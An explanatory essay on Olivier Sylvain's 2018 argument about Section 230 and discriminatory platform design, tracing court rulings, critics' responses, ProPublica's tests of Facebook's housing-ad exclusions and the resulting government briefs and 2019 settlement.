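# Olivier Sylvain's "Discriminatory Designs on User Data" and the civil rights cases against Facebook's advertising system

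## Section 230, fair housing law and Facebook's ad categories before 2018

On April 1, 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, published "Discriminatory Designs on User Data," an essay by Fordham law professor Olivier Sylvain. Sylvain argued that American law shields online platforms from too many lawsuits, especially when the way they collect, sort and sell access to user data helps other people discriminate. His main examples were Airbnb, where hosts could turn guests away after seeing their names and photographs, and Facebook, where landlords could exclude groups of users from seeing an apartment ad.

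### Section 230 and its early reading

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, in 1996. Its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), protects online services from liability by providing that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. "Interactive computer service" covers nearly any website, app or internet provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

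That definition limits the immunity. Because responsibility can be partial, a user and a platform can both be content providers for the same post, and a platform has no protection for content it helped to develop. Congress did not define "development", and much of the litigation since has been about what the word means.

A separate provision, (c)(2)(A), protects a service that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that this protection is narrower than (c)(1) because it covers only good-faith takedowns, while courts have applied (c)(1) to decisions both to distribute material and to take it down.

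Section 230 also lists exceptions to its immunity, but no civil rights law is among them. The immunity does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims, claims under the federal electronic communications privacy law, or state laws consistent with the section. Congress added certain sex trafficking claims to the list on April 11, 2018, ten days after Sylvain's essay appeared.

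Courts settled early on a broad reading of (c)(1), in a case that Kenneth Zeran brought against America Online. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person used an America Online bulletin board to post a hoax ad for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The ad gave "Ken" as the contact and listed the Seattle home number of Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to the company at once, but new ads kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued America Online for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen out later posts.

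The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against Zeran. In *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) wrote that Section 230 bars any claim that would make a service liable for information originating with a third party, including claims over a publisher's ordinary decisions, such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something. Wilkinson found two purposes behind the law. Congress wanted to prevent services from restricting what people could post because they feared liability for millions of postings. It also wanted to undo *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York decision that treated an online service as a publisher partly because the service screened its bulletin boards. Under that rule, a company took on more legal risk by moderating than by doing nothing.

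Zeran's best argument was that America Online had notice, because he had told it about the posts repeatedly. In defamation law, a distributor such as a bookseller or newsstand is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, of the defamatory material. Wilkinson answered that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so (c)(1) covers it too. His practical reasoning has lasted longer than this point about definitions. If a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to make a legal judgment about every complaint it received. Since it could be liable only for leaving a post up, it would tend to take the post down whether or not the complaint was sound. Lawyers use the term "collateral censorship" when a platform removes other people's lawful speech because it fears liability for unlawful speech.

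According to Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, a set of teaching materials, courts have followed the decision in virtually every case since. But the Seventh Circuit questioned it in *Doe v. GTE* (2003), asking why Congress would give the heading "Good Samaritan" to a provision that rewarded companies for doing nothing. The court suggested narrower readings, including one in which (c)(1) would block only claims that depend on treating the service as a publisher, such as defamation, and leave states free to regulate the service as an intermediary.

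### What the Fair Housing Act forbids in advertising

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 now forbids housing discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (mainly having children at home) or national origin. A protected class is a group defined by one of these traits. Two of the Act's provisions matter for advertising. Section 3604(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or otherwise make it unavailable, because of a protected trait; a parallel provision, 3604(f), covers disability. Section 3604(c) addresses advertising directly and forbids anyone to make, print or publish a housing ad "that indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on any of these traits, or to cause someone else to do so.

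Section 3604(c) applies to more than landlords. Courts have enforced it against newspapers since the early 1970s, and in 2005 the Second Circuit applied it to Space Hunters, a firm that referred prospective tenants to people with rooms to rent. A plaintiff also does not have to prove the advertiser's intent. The Second Circuit's test is whether an ordinary reader would take the ad to express a forbidden preference.

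A housing ad with neutral wording can still break the law because of how its audience is chosen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2018), a brief in one of the later lawsuits against Facebook, traces this rule to Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations. Under those regulations, it is discriminatory to select "media or locations" for housing ads in a way that denies information to part of the market because of a protected trait. In 2014, a federal court in Tennessee allowed a claim to proceed against a housing company that had allegedly advertised only in Spanish-language outlets. Newspaper advertisers could choose their audience only roughly, by choosing the paper, but on a platform that decides person by person who sees an ad, the choice of audience can exclude people without any sign of it in the ad's wording.

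Plaintiffs can prove housing discrimination in two ways. Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord turns away families with children. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class without adequate justification, and the plaintiff need not prove a motive. A limit of one person per bedroom could qualify because it shuts out many families. Under a rule that HUD issued in 2013, the plaintiff must first show that the practice causes the unequal effect. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest as well. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive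 Communities Project*, but warned that a statistical gap alone is not enough.

The distinction between intentional discrimination and disparate impact matters when advertisers use data to choose their audience. The pages a user has liked or the places they have visited can serve as proxies, data points that stand in for a protected trait because they correlate with it. An advertiser who picks a proxy in order to avoid Black tenants discriminates intentionally. If the advertiser picks the same data point for an innocent reason, the audience may be the same, but a plaintiff can rely only on disparate impact.

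### Craigslist and Roommates.com

In the spring of 2008, two federal appeals courts decided how Section 230 applied to claims under the Fair Housing Act. In the first case, a Chicago civil rights group sued the classified ads site Craigslist under section 3604(c) of the Act because some of its housing notices read "NO MINORITIES" or "No children". A newspaper that printed those notices would have been liable.

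Craigslist won, though the Seventh Circuit did not adopt the sweeping immunity of *Zeran*. In *Chicago Lawyers Comm v. Craigslist Inc*, Easterbrook (2008), then the circuit's chief judge, quoted the doubts from *Doe v. GTE* at length and noted that (c)(1) does not contain the word "immunity". He decided the case on a narrower ground. Craigslist had not written the ads, so it could be liable under 3604(c) only as their publisher, and (c)(1) forbids courts to treat it that way. The civil rights group objected that Congress had never thought about housing ads when it passed Section 230. Easterbrook agreed but found this irrelevant, because Congress writes general statutes so that it does not have to go through every source of liability one at a time, and it had made no exception for 3604(c).

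The group also argued that Craigslist had "caused" the ads by giving people somewhere to post them. Easterbrook replied that, by the same logic, people who save money cause bank robberies. To cause a discriminatory ad, a company would have to bring about the particular statement or its discriminatory content. Nothing on Craigslist induced anyone to state a preference; the site did not, for example, charge less for discriminatory listings.

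The court also considered that users posted more than 30 million notices a month on a system run by fewer than 30 people. A filter for the word "white" would have blocked "red brick house with white trim". The group could still sue the landlords, who were easy to find through their ads.

Weeks later an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To sign up, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to give their preferences about a roommate on the same points. They chose their answers from menus the company had written, and the site used those answers to decide which listings each user would see. Users could also fill in a blank "Additional Comments" box, where some wrote things like "prefer white Male roommates" and "NOT looking for black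 muslims".

The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site's required questions, the searches restricted by users' answers or the system that matched users by those answers. It did protect the comment box, although the language there was far more offensive. Under what has become known as the material contribution test, a site helps to develop content, and so loses immunity for it, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the content".

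Under the test, if a landlord types "no children" into an empty field on Craigslist, the site has not contributed to the illegality, because it supplied only a place to type. The same was true of the comment box on Roommates.com. But if a site writes a question about children, requires an answer before anyone can proceed and then hides the listing from parents, it has contributed to the discrimination the law forbids. Making content more visible or better organized does not count, because it adds nothing to the content's illegality. Making the content possible does not count either, because every host does that. The test applies to each feature separately, so a company can be immune for one part of a page but not for another.

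Roommates.com lost its claim to immunity in 2008 but won the case four years later. The 2008 ruling decided only that the suit could go ahead. The trial court then found that the site's questions and matching violated the Fair Housing Act, ordered the company to stop and awarded the fair housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit overturned all of this in 2012. Kozinski (2012), in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com*, held that the Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. The Act applies to a "dwelling", which Kozinski, the circuit's chief judge, read as an independent living unit, so that the law stops "at the front door". A wider reading was possible, but it would have raised serious constitutional doubts about the government's power to control whom people live with. Since choosing a roommate by sex or family status was lawful, helping people to do it was lawful too,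 and the court ordered judgment for the company.

The best-known case of a platform losing Section 230 immunity over housing discrimination therefore ended in a win for the platform. The main text of Sylvain's essay discusses the 2012 decision only for its ruling that the fair housing groups had the right to sue. Leaving out the outcome only slightly weakens the essay's use of the case as a precedent. Kozinski ruled for the company because he found that the Fair Housing Act does not cover shared homes, and he wrote that the site's conduct would quite clearly have violated the Act if it did. A platform that helped landlords screen out tenants could not use the same defense.

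### ProPublica's tests of Facebook's ad tools

Landlords advertised on Facebook. The company sorted users into categories of demographics, interests and behavior, based on what they posted, where they logged in and what they browsed on and off the site. According to the fair housing groups that sued Facebook in 2018, advertisers using its Ads Manager tool could include or exclude any of these categories by picking from a menu or typing into a search box. A graph showed the size of the remaining audience.

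Facebook called some of the categories "ethnic affinity" and later renamed them "multicultural affinity". They grouped users by cultural associations and inclinations, and Facebook did not present them as records of anyone's race. Facebook's software, rather than its staff, seems to have created them. Sylvain called them predictive proxies for race and ethnicity.

Neither 2008 ruling applies neatly to Facebook's exclusion tool. Advertisers could ignore the exclusion menu, just as Roommates.com users could leave the comment box empty. But Facebook wrote the menu, decided which users belonged in each category and carried out the exclusions itself.

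ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the tool twice. For the first report, on October 28, 2016, Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. HUD opened an investigation into Facebook's advertising practices that November. Facebook promised to reform its policies and tools and began requiring advertisers to certify that they would not discriminate in violation of civil rights laws.

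A certification depends on the advertiser's honesty, and a year later ProPublica tested whether Facebook did anything to enforce it. On November 21, 2017, Angwin, Ariana Tobin and Madeleine Varner reported that they had bought dozens of rental housing ads and asked Facebook to hide them from Spanish speakers, Argentine expatriates, African Americans, Jews, people interested in Islam, mothers of high school students and anyone whose interests included wheelchair ramps. Facebook accepted the exclusions. The U.S. Department of Justice later pointed out that these groups together matched all seven grounds on which the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination.

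## The 2018 essay, its critics and Sylvain's later proposals

Sylvain's essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, appeared four months after ProPublica's second test and used Facebook's ad tools as evidence in a broader argument about Section 230. Sylvain argued that Congress and the courts had protected online services because they saw them as conduits, carrying more material than anyone could check. The essay contends that the big platforms no longer fit that description, because they draw information out of their users, sort it with software and sell access to the results. According to Sylvain, some of the features they build for this purpose predictably help people discriminate illegally, whether or not anyone at the company intends it, and a company that can sort its users so finely cannot convincingly claim that policing its service is unworkable. Sylvain concluded that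 courts should stop assuming platforms are neutral and should ask how a particular design enables a particular harm.

To show whom the immunity harms, Sylvain discussed nonconsensual pornography, nude images shared without the consent of the person in them. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a woman sued over a fake dating profile her ex-boyfriend had made, which included nude photographs and her work address and phone number. Strangers came looking for her at work. Courts have generally held that sites have no duty to take such images down, and the people harmed are mostly young women.

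On April 6, 2018, the Institute published three responses. Cornell Tech law professor James Grimmelmann was skeptical, as was Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform liability and former associate general counsel at Google. Danielle Keats Citron, a legal scholar who had long written about online abuse, mostly agreed with Sylvain but wanted a different remedy.

### Whether immunity depends on being passive

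In *To Err Is Platform* (2018), Grimmelmann disputed the starting point, arguing that the best reason for the immunity is to prevent collateral censorship, which is a danger whether a platform is active or passive. Suppose someone posts a YouTube video accusing an ex-spouse of neglecting their children. The poster knows whether the accusation is true, but YouTube would have to investigate, however actively it ranks and recommends videos. If it risks liability for leaving such videos up, it will remove true accusations along with false ones.

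Grimmelmann named two situations in which this argument about the harm from mistakes fails. If platforms can filter accurately, liability will lead them to remove little lawful speech. And if the unlawful material is plentiful or harmful enough, losing some lawful speech may be worth it. He also said any exception to the immunity must be clear enough that a platform it doesn't apply to can win in court cheaply and reliably. Otherwise the legal bills alone would push platforms into removing too much.

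*Zeran* supports Grimmelmann more than Sylvain on this point. Wilkinson read the statute as encouraging services to screen their users' posts, and a service that does so is not passive. So Sylvain has to show both that platforms curate what users see and that curating helps them tell lawful material from unlawful.

Keller objected that passivity, or "neutrality", makes a poor legal test. In *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability* (2018), she pointed out that the European Union's top court protects only passive hosts, yet found Google immune for ads that it ranked partly by payment. A federal court in California called a site neutral even though the plaintiff alleged that its software mined users' posts for meaning and steered people toward illegal material. Every site must also put its content in some order, which favors some posts over others. A strict neutrality test would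 take immunity away from search engines, whose purpose is ranking, and from a forum that allows only posts about knitting.

Sylvain had proposed something close to a neutrality test a month before the essay. In *Intermediary Design Duties* (2018), a longer article in the *Connecticut Law Review*, he argued that courts should protect only true conduits and services that take good-faith steps to remove or block illegal content. A company would lose the immunity if it processed user data and published it in a secondary market, such as advertising, in ways that its users did not knowingly or directly benefit from. This test is more definite than "neutrality", but it has little to do with discrimination. It would cover Facebook's entire ad business, including one of Sylvain's examples of legitimate targeting, a publisher of Urdu books that wants to reach people interested in Pakistani culture.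 Facebook would lose a quick way of getting a bad lawsuit over that ad dismissed, which was Grimmelmann's worry, but it would not be liable, because the ad breaks no law.

### Airbnb's guest profiles

Airbnb required guests to create profiles with their real names and phone numbers, and encouraged them to add a real photograph, so that hosts and guests would trust each other. Sylvain argued that the same information lets hosts guess a guest's race and turn the guest away because of it. One guest reported that a host had canceled her reservation with a message that included "One word says it all. Asian."

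Sylvain's main evidence was a field experiment that Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky published in 2017. They compared how hosts responded to guests who were identical except for their names, which were either distinctively African American or distinctively white. *Intermediary Design Duties* reports that guests with African American names received a positive response about 42 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guests with white names. The Knight essay gives the difference as 16 percent, which is the gap of eight percentage points as a share of the white guests' rate.

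Since only the names differed, hosts must have been reacting to the names. This helps Sylvain's argument, because the name was the part of the profile that Airbnb required. Civil rights groups had focused on the photographs, but removing them would not have closed this gap. The experiment did not test what would happen if Airbnb hid names until after a booking. Some hosts might have canceled once they learned who was coming.

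Airbnb had already responded to complaints by commissioning a review by Laura Murphy, a civil rights attorney. She found a pattern of discrimination, and the company adopted all her recommendations. New users had to promise to treat everyone without bias. Airbnb also promoted "instant bookings", which guests could complete without an elaborate profile. Sylvain objected that this created two tiers, because guests could have a personal connection with their host or protection from discrimination, but not both. Instant bookings also weakened any claim that elaborate profiles were technically necessary, since Airbnb could evidently take bookings without them.

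Keller doubted that Section 230 was the obstacle here. She wrote that hosts who share their homes may not be violating the Fair Housing Act, citing Kozinski's 2012 ruling on roommates. She added that photographs have legitimate uses and that banning them might violate the First Amendment. To prevent age discrimination by employers, California had barred the film database IMDb from showing actors' ages, but a federal court had recently struck down that law. If Airbnb did break the law by making guests reveal their race, it would probably have no immunity, because Roommates.com had lost its immunity for requiring answers about protected traits.

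Keller's point about shared homes does not apply to a host who rents out a whole apartment. Her comparison with Roommates.com is also inexact, because that site asked directly about sex and children, while Airbnb asked for a name, which is only a proxy for race. Airbnb could argue that it was still immune under Section 230, which Sylvain noted the company and its defenders routinely cited over hosts' conduct, including discrimination. But a court that did not see a name field as a question about race might not find a violation of the Fair Housing Act either, and then Keller would be right that changing Section 230 would achieve nothing.

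### Facebook's ad categories

The Facebook example is stronger, because the company itself created the categories that landlords used to exclude people. Facebook argued in the early class actions that it offered a "neutral tool". It said that advertisers decided whom to reach, and that helping them do so was publishing, which Section 230 protects. Sylvain replied that the alleged discrimination would have been impossible "but for" Facebook's use of its data to generate the categories.

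That reply is not enough because, as Grimmelmann observed, even a passive host is a "but-for" cause of whatever people post on it, and the material contribution test requires more than that. Sylvain made a better version of the argument in *Intermediary Design Duties*, where he wrote that Facebook's software took data with no obvious connection to race and turned it into groupings that nobody could have seen before. A bigoted landlord could use these groupings to hide a racial motive. Users had also not provided their information so that advertisers could use it to discriminate against them.

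The same article gives the case for Facebook. An affinity category could include people of any race. Facebook did not require users to state their race, whereas Roommates.com had required its users to state their sex. Nor did Facebook require advertisers to express a preference. Many uses of the categories were harmless, such as showing Black women advertisements for hair products made for them. In the Knight essay, Sylvain conceded that existing doctrine "could very well lead courts to side with Facebook". The federal government soon argued in court, as Sylvain had, that the company was responsible for its own tools.

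Sylvain criticized ad targeting, in which an advertiser uses the platform's tools to define who may see an ad. He did not examine ad delivery, the later stage at which Facebook's own system chooses which of those users see it. The distinction matters for Section 230 because Facebook can't say that the advertiser made the choice at the delivery stage.

Keller again began with what the law forbids. Sylvain had mentioned that Facebook let advertisers reach almost 2,300 people through categories such as "Jew hater", which its software had generated from users' interests. Keller replied that such categories are repugnant but lawful, as is using them to target ads. Targeting by race is generally lawful too, except in ads for housing, jobs and possibly credit. Even for those ads, she thought it unclear whether a company breaks the law by offering a tool that has both lawful and unlawful uses. She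 compared the tool to the video recorder, whose makers the Supreme Court refused to hold liable for customers' copyright violations. If the Fair Housing Act did apply, then without Section 230, Facebook would have to prohibit and remove discriminatory housing ads, which it said it already did. Keller concluded that the problem "may be largely theoretical".

ProPublica's second test is a good answer to that last point, because Facebook accepted the ads despite its policy. A company that might owe damages has more reason to check that its policy works. Keller's doubt about whether the tool was illegal is harder to answer, because even without Section 230, a plaintiff would have to prove that Facebook had violated the Fair Housing Act.

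### What sorting reveals about illegality

Sylvain also argued that the platforms' skill at sorting material weakened a claim courts had long accepted, that online services handle too much of it to police. The same companies were already curating that material with automated processes "that would seem unworkable were they not working so well".

Grimmelmann answered that a platform that can sort content in one way cannot necessarily sort it in another. Ranking videos by length, or ads by what a user has liked before, does not reveal whether a video is pornographic or an ad is hateful. Many sites can probably detect pornography automatically, but they can almost never detect whether the person shown agreed to its distribution, because the video does not contain that information. Facebook's rules on hate speech showed how badly platforms judge meaning. They allowed the sentence "Poor black people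 should still sit at the back of the bus", because it attacked only a subset of a protected group, but banned "White men are assholes".

Grimmelmann allowed that Facebook's ad categories might be different. Employees probably knew about a category as large as "African American (US)", which is fairly obviously a proxy for race. Probably no one at the company knew about "how to burn jews" until ProPublica reported it. He asked what Facebook would have to do to find every equally vile category, and how many innocent ones it would remove by mistake.

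Facebook could screen housing ads without solving that problem. It would have to recognize that an ad offers housing and check whether the advertiser has excluded a category that stands for a protected trait, and Facebook wrote the list of categories itself. *Intermediary Design Duties* records that in February 2017 Facebook announced it would reject housing, job and credit ads that used its multicultural categories, so it evidently thought the task was feasible. ProPublica's results later that year showed that it was doing this badly.

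Grimmelmann's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. He thought exceptions to Section 230 were easier to justify where the underlying law was clear, and gave copyright as an example, since software can recognize a nearly identical copy of a song. The case is similarly clear when a landlord excludes African Americans from the audience for an apartment ad. It is less clear when the landlord excludes people based on the pages they have liked, since a plaintiff would have to prove that the pages were a proxy for race.

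### The remedy and Citron's alternative

Sylvain proposed that courts let plaintiffs sue platforms that "knowingly or negligently" facilitate the distribution of harmful content. Platforms that tried in good faith to block or remove such content would have a safe harbor. He did not propose strict liability, under which a platform would be liable for harm even if it had been careful. He added that Congress could write an explicit exception to Section 230 for violations of civil rights laws.

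Sylvain thought courts could examine a site's design without any new statutory language, as the Ninth Circuit had done with Roommates.com. He also thought Facebook might win under existing doctrine. These views are consistent, since a court may be free to rule for a plaintiff without being obliged to. But his proposal would require a bigger change than the Roommates.com ruling suggests. Under a negligence standard, a platform could be liable for carelessness about content it had not helped to develop, and *Zeran* had ruled out that kind of liability.

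*Intermediary Design Duties* suggests a way around *Zeran*, which is to read (c)(1) as a description of who is covered, so that the immunity itself comes from (c)(2)(A), which requires good faith. The Seventh Circuit raised a similar possibility in *Doe v. GTE* but did not adopt it. It is unclear whether a platform that means well but is careless would be immune under this reading. Facebook's certification requirement, for example, may have been a sincere attempt to stop discrimination, but it did not stop ProPublica's ads.

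Citron would have judged Facebook by whether its efforts were reasonable. In *Section 230's Challenge to Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2018), she agreed with Sylvain about design but was more confident about existing law. She argued that Section 230 should not block a lawsuit over a discriminatory design at all, because the suit is about the platform's own conduct. She pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's case against Craig Brittain, who ran a revenge porn site. The agency had accused him of exploiting information that people had shared in confidence, rather than of publishing what others had written.

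In case courts disagreed, Citron wanted Congress to change the general rule. She opposed a list of exceptions because it would leave gaps and Congress would probably fail to update it. With Benjamin Wittes, she had drafted an amendment that would limit (c)(1) to a service "that takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". What counts as reasonable would depend on the service and the available technology. A network with millions of posts a day could not answer every complaint within a day, but it might be able to detect copies of material already found unlawful. Citron replied to those who feared that liability would ruin online speech that employers had made similar predictions when courts began to recognize workplace sexual harassment claims, and that those predictions had not come true.

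Citron's test deals with well-meaning but careless platforms better than Sylvain's. It does worse on Grimmelmann's demand for clarity, because a platform could not be sure its steps were reasonable until a court had ruled that they were. Keller warned that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot withstand that kind of uncertainty. Facebook had supported the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, while advocates for start-ups had opposed it. With a civil rights exception, companies would at least know which laws they had to worry about, so Grimmelmann's concern for clarity favors the kind of narrow exception that Citron rejected.

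Keller did not endorse a test based on what the platform knew, but she thought it would be easier to discuss than one based on neutrality, because courts around the world have experience with it. People can abuse rules based on complaints to suppress speech, as Wilkinson had described in *Zeran*. Ecuador's government, for example, had used false copyright claims to suppress criticism. Some countries, including Brazil and India, deal with this by not treating a platform as knowing that certain content is illegal until a court has ruled on it.

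### Sylvain's proposals in 2021 and 2026

Grimmelmann had ended by asking for an explanation of how to separate good content from bad "quickly, cheaply, reliably and at scale". Sylvain returned to the subject in *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform*, published in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* in November 2021. He noted that courts had begun to look harder at design. That year the Ninth Circuit had let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a crash after one of them used the filter in a car going more than 100 miles per hour. The court held that the claim was about the app's design and did not treat the company as a publisher.

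Even so, Sylvain now thought that relying on courts was not enough and that Congress should amend the statute. He wrote that platforms should have no immunity to the extent that their designs "produce outcomes that conflict with" established consumer protection and civil rights laws. At a minimum, he argued, the law should treat companies with much more skepticism when they know their systems are causing harm and can stop it. He proposed a legal duty for companies to block or prevent the amplification or delivery of content they know is unlawful.

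Sylvain wanted the law on discriminatory ads to focus on results rather than on the data or process that produced them. A rule against using race as an input would not be enough, because software can find combinations of seemingly neutral facts, such as tastes in food, that act as a proxy for race. This extended his 2018 argument from ad targeting to ad delivery. He also wanted plaintiffs to get discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, before a company could invoke Section 230. People who never see an ad do not know they missed it, and the company holds the records of who saw it. Sylvain disclosed that he had been a consultant in one of the civil rights cases that Facebook settled in 2019.

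The 2021 proposal only partly answers Grimmelmann. Requiring both knowledge and the ability to prevent the harm is narrower than the 2018 negligence standard. But a company can produce a discriminatory result without knowing it, and Sylvain did not fully explain how the two standards fit together. He also did not say how large a difference in results would be unlawful. Disparate impact law could supply a method, but applying it takes experts and time. Discovery would make it more expensive for an innocent platform to win, which is probably unavoidable if the only evidence is inside the company.

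Sylvain also cited a Senate bill that would have required platforms to remove content within four days of being notified that a court had found it unlawful. The bill would reduce the risk of collateral censorship, much like the rules Keller described in Brazil and India. It would do little for someone looking for an apartment, since the landlord would usually have found a tenant long before a court ruled on the ad.

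His book *Reclaiming the Internet*, which Columbia Global Reports published on March 17, 2026, takes a different approach. In the podcast interview *How to Reclaim the Internet*, Sylvain blamed Congress for the immunity but did not call for its repeal. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the business model through data minimization, which limits how much information companies collect, and purpose limitations, which restrict what they may use it for. He also wanted product safety rules like those for cars, toys and food. The book covers much more than discrimination, including, according to the publisher's description, fatal TikTok challenges and people's dependence on AI chatbots.

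Rules on data avoid much of Grimmelmann's problem, because a regulator can enforce them without deciding whether any particular post is lawful. They also revive an idea from *Intermediary Design Duties*, that companies should not take what users share for one purpose and exploit it in another market. Under a strict purpose limitation, Facebook might not have been allowed to turn people's likes and browsing into ethnic affinity categories for advertisers. But a landlord could still exclude people by age, sex or neighborhood if Facebook were allowed to hold that information and use it for ads. To prevent that, lawmakers would need a rule specific to housing ads, and someone would have to enforce it against the platform.

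## The HUD and Justice Department cases against Facebook, 2018 to 2022

The first lawsuit over Facebook's ad categories came well before Sylvain's essay. On November 3, 2016, six days after ProPublica's first report, a group of plaintiffs sued Facebook in federal court in California (*Onuoha v. Facebook*). They alleged that Facebook sorted users by race and national origin and let property owners use the results to hide housing ads from some of them, according to the US Department of Justice's case summary, *Onuoha v. Facebook (N.D. Cal.)*.

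Four nonprofit fair housing groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, brought a second suit in New York on March 27, 2018, five days before the essay came out. The groups had run their own tests and said that Facebook had accepted 40 ads that winter that excluded home seekers because of their sex or family status, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Strikes Back Against DOJ Over Illegal Housing Ads*. They also objected to categories such as people interested in disabled parking permits or in the Spanish-language broadcaster Telemundo.

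Facebook asked both courts to dismiss the claims under Section 230, using the defense that Sylvain criticized in his essay. In New York, it described its products as "neutral targeting tools that third parties may (or may not) choose to use", as quoted in MediaPost's *DOJ Sides Against Facebook, Argues Company Should Face Civil Rights Suit*. It said that, unlike Roommates.com, it did not require answers, and it compared itself to a newspaper that sells space in its sports section to a sporting goods store.

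### The Justice Department's three grounds

On August 13, 2018, HUD's fair housing office filed an administrative complaint against Facebook. Four days later, the U.S. Department of Justice entered the New York case with a statement of interest, a brief that the government may file in a lawsuit between other parties. The judge had to assume at that stage that the groups' allegations were true, so the department limited itself to arguing, on three grounds, that those facts, if proved, would make Facebook an information content provider.

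The first was that Facebook mined its users' data to create the categories. Users had to state their sex to open an account, and they could not opt out of the conclusions Facebook drew from the pages they visited or the ads they clicked. Many could not find out that Facebook had labeled them as interested in "English as a Second Language", for example. The department compared this to *Fraley v. Facebook*, a 2011 case in which a California court denied Facebook immunity for "Sponsored Stories". Those ads turned a user's click into an apparent endorsement and showed it to the user's friends.

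This ground was strongest for sex, because Facebook required users to state it, as Roommates.com had, and weaker for race, which Facebook only inferred. *Fraley* is also an imperfect precedent, because Facebook had produced the endorsements that the plaintiffs in that case objected to, and a hidden list of users is less obviously "content" than an endorsement is.

The second ground partly addressed that problem. The department argued that the menus themselves were content, because they were material on the internet, and that Facebook alone had written them. By offering landlords options such as excluding "moms of preschool kids", Facebook invited them to express an illegal preference. Facebook had cited a ruling that gave immunity to the dating app Grindr, which also used menus. The department answered that Grindr's menus covered lawful things, such as sexual preferences. Grindr was sued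 over harassment, which no menu had offered, whereas on Facebook choosing the option was itself the violation. The department did not have a full answer to the point that advertisers could ignore the menus.

The third ground was that Facebook used its own algorithms to deliver the ads. When a landlord excluded parents, Facebook identified the parents and withheld the ad from them, much as Roommates.com had hidden listings from people with children. The department also rejected the comparison to a newspaper's sports section, because anyone can pick up a newspaper and read it. In this brief, "delivery" mostly meant carrying out exclusions the advertiser had chosen. The department did not yet argue that Facebook might discriminate even when the advertiser had excluded no one.

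Facebook replied that it offered "a generic advertising service" whose tools had "predominantly lawful uses", since most of its ads had nothing to do with housing. This argument resembles Keller's comparison with the video recorder. But a company that sells a video recorder cannot control how the buyer uses it, while Facebook reviewed each ad and could turn off particular options just for housing ads. It also promoted its ad tools to the housing industry with a "success story" about a real estate agency. Around the same time, Facebook announced that it would remove more than 5,000 targeting options, saying that "minimizing the risk of abuse is more important" than their legitimate uses.

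The US Department of Justice made a similar argument in the *Onuoha* case on November 16, in its *United States' Statement of Interest* (2018). It also responded to *Goddard v. Google*, one of the best precedents for Facebook. Google had offered advertisers a tool that suggested keywords, including "free ringtone", a phrase that the plaintiff associated with fraudulent ads. A California court held that the tool was neutral and that Google was immune. The department pointed out that advertising free ringtones is legal, whereas excluding people from a housing ad because of their race is not.

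The department also argued that the plaintiffs' theory would not require Facebook to police what ads said, because Facebook's alleged violation was its own role in excluding people. This answers Grimmelmann's worry about collateral censorship well, since Facebook could comply by removing an option from its menu. The department took no position on whether the allegations were true or whether the plaintiffs should win.

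### How close the government came to Sylvain

Sylvain and the Justice Department both argued that Facebook was responsible for categories it had made from its users' data, and both relied on the Roommates.com case. But Sylvain thought existing doctrine might well favor Facebook, and he wanted courts to expose platforms to liability for negligence. The department accepted that Facebook was immune when it merely hosted users' posts, but argued that Facebook would lose under the existing material contribution test. If the department was right, the law did not have to change to cover the essay's main example.

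There is no sign that the essay influenced the government. HUD opened its inquiry in November 2016, seventeen months before the essay appeared. The table of authorities in the August 2018 brief lists cases, statutes and regulations but no scholarship. Neither statement of interest cites Sylvain, nor do HUD's 2019 charge or the 2022 complaint and settlement. His ideas could have reached the private plaintiffs more directly, since he was a consultant in one of the cases that Facebook settled in 2019. But their lawyers could easily have developed the same argument on their own from the Roommates.com ruling.

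### The private settlement of March 2019

Neither court ruled on Facebook's Section 230 defense. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Facebook (Onuoha v. Facebook)*, Facebook settled three civil rights lawsuits in March 2019, including *Onuoha* and the National Fair Housing Alliance case, along with two complaints before the federal employment discrimination agency.

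Facebook agreed to create a separate process for placing housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers using it could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code, or use categories "describing or appearing to relate to protected classes". Facebook also agreed to use software or human review to identify housing ads before approving them. It would put active housing ads in a library that anyone could search, so people an advertiser had left out could still look for the ad.

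The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that took an advertiser's list of people, such as its existing customers, and found other Facebook users who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences, which did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code, but could still use people's online behavior.

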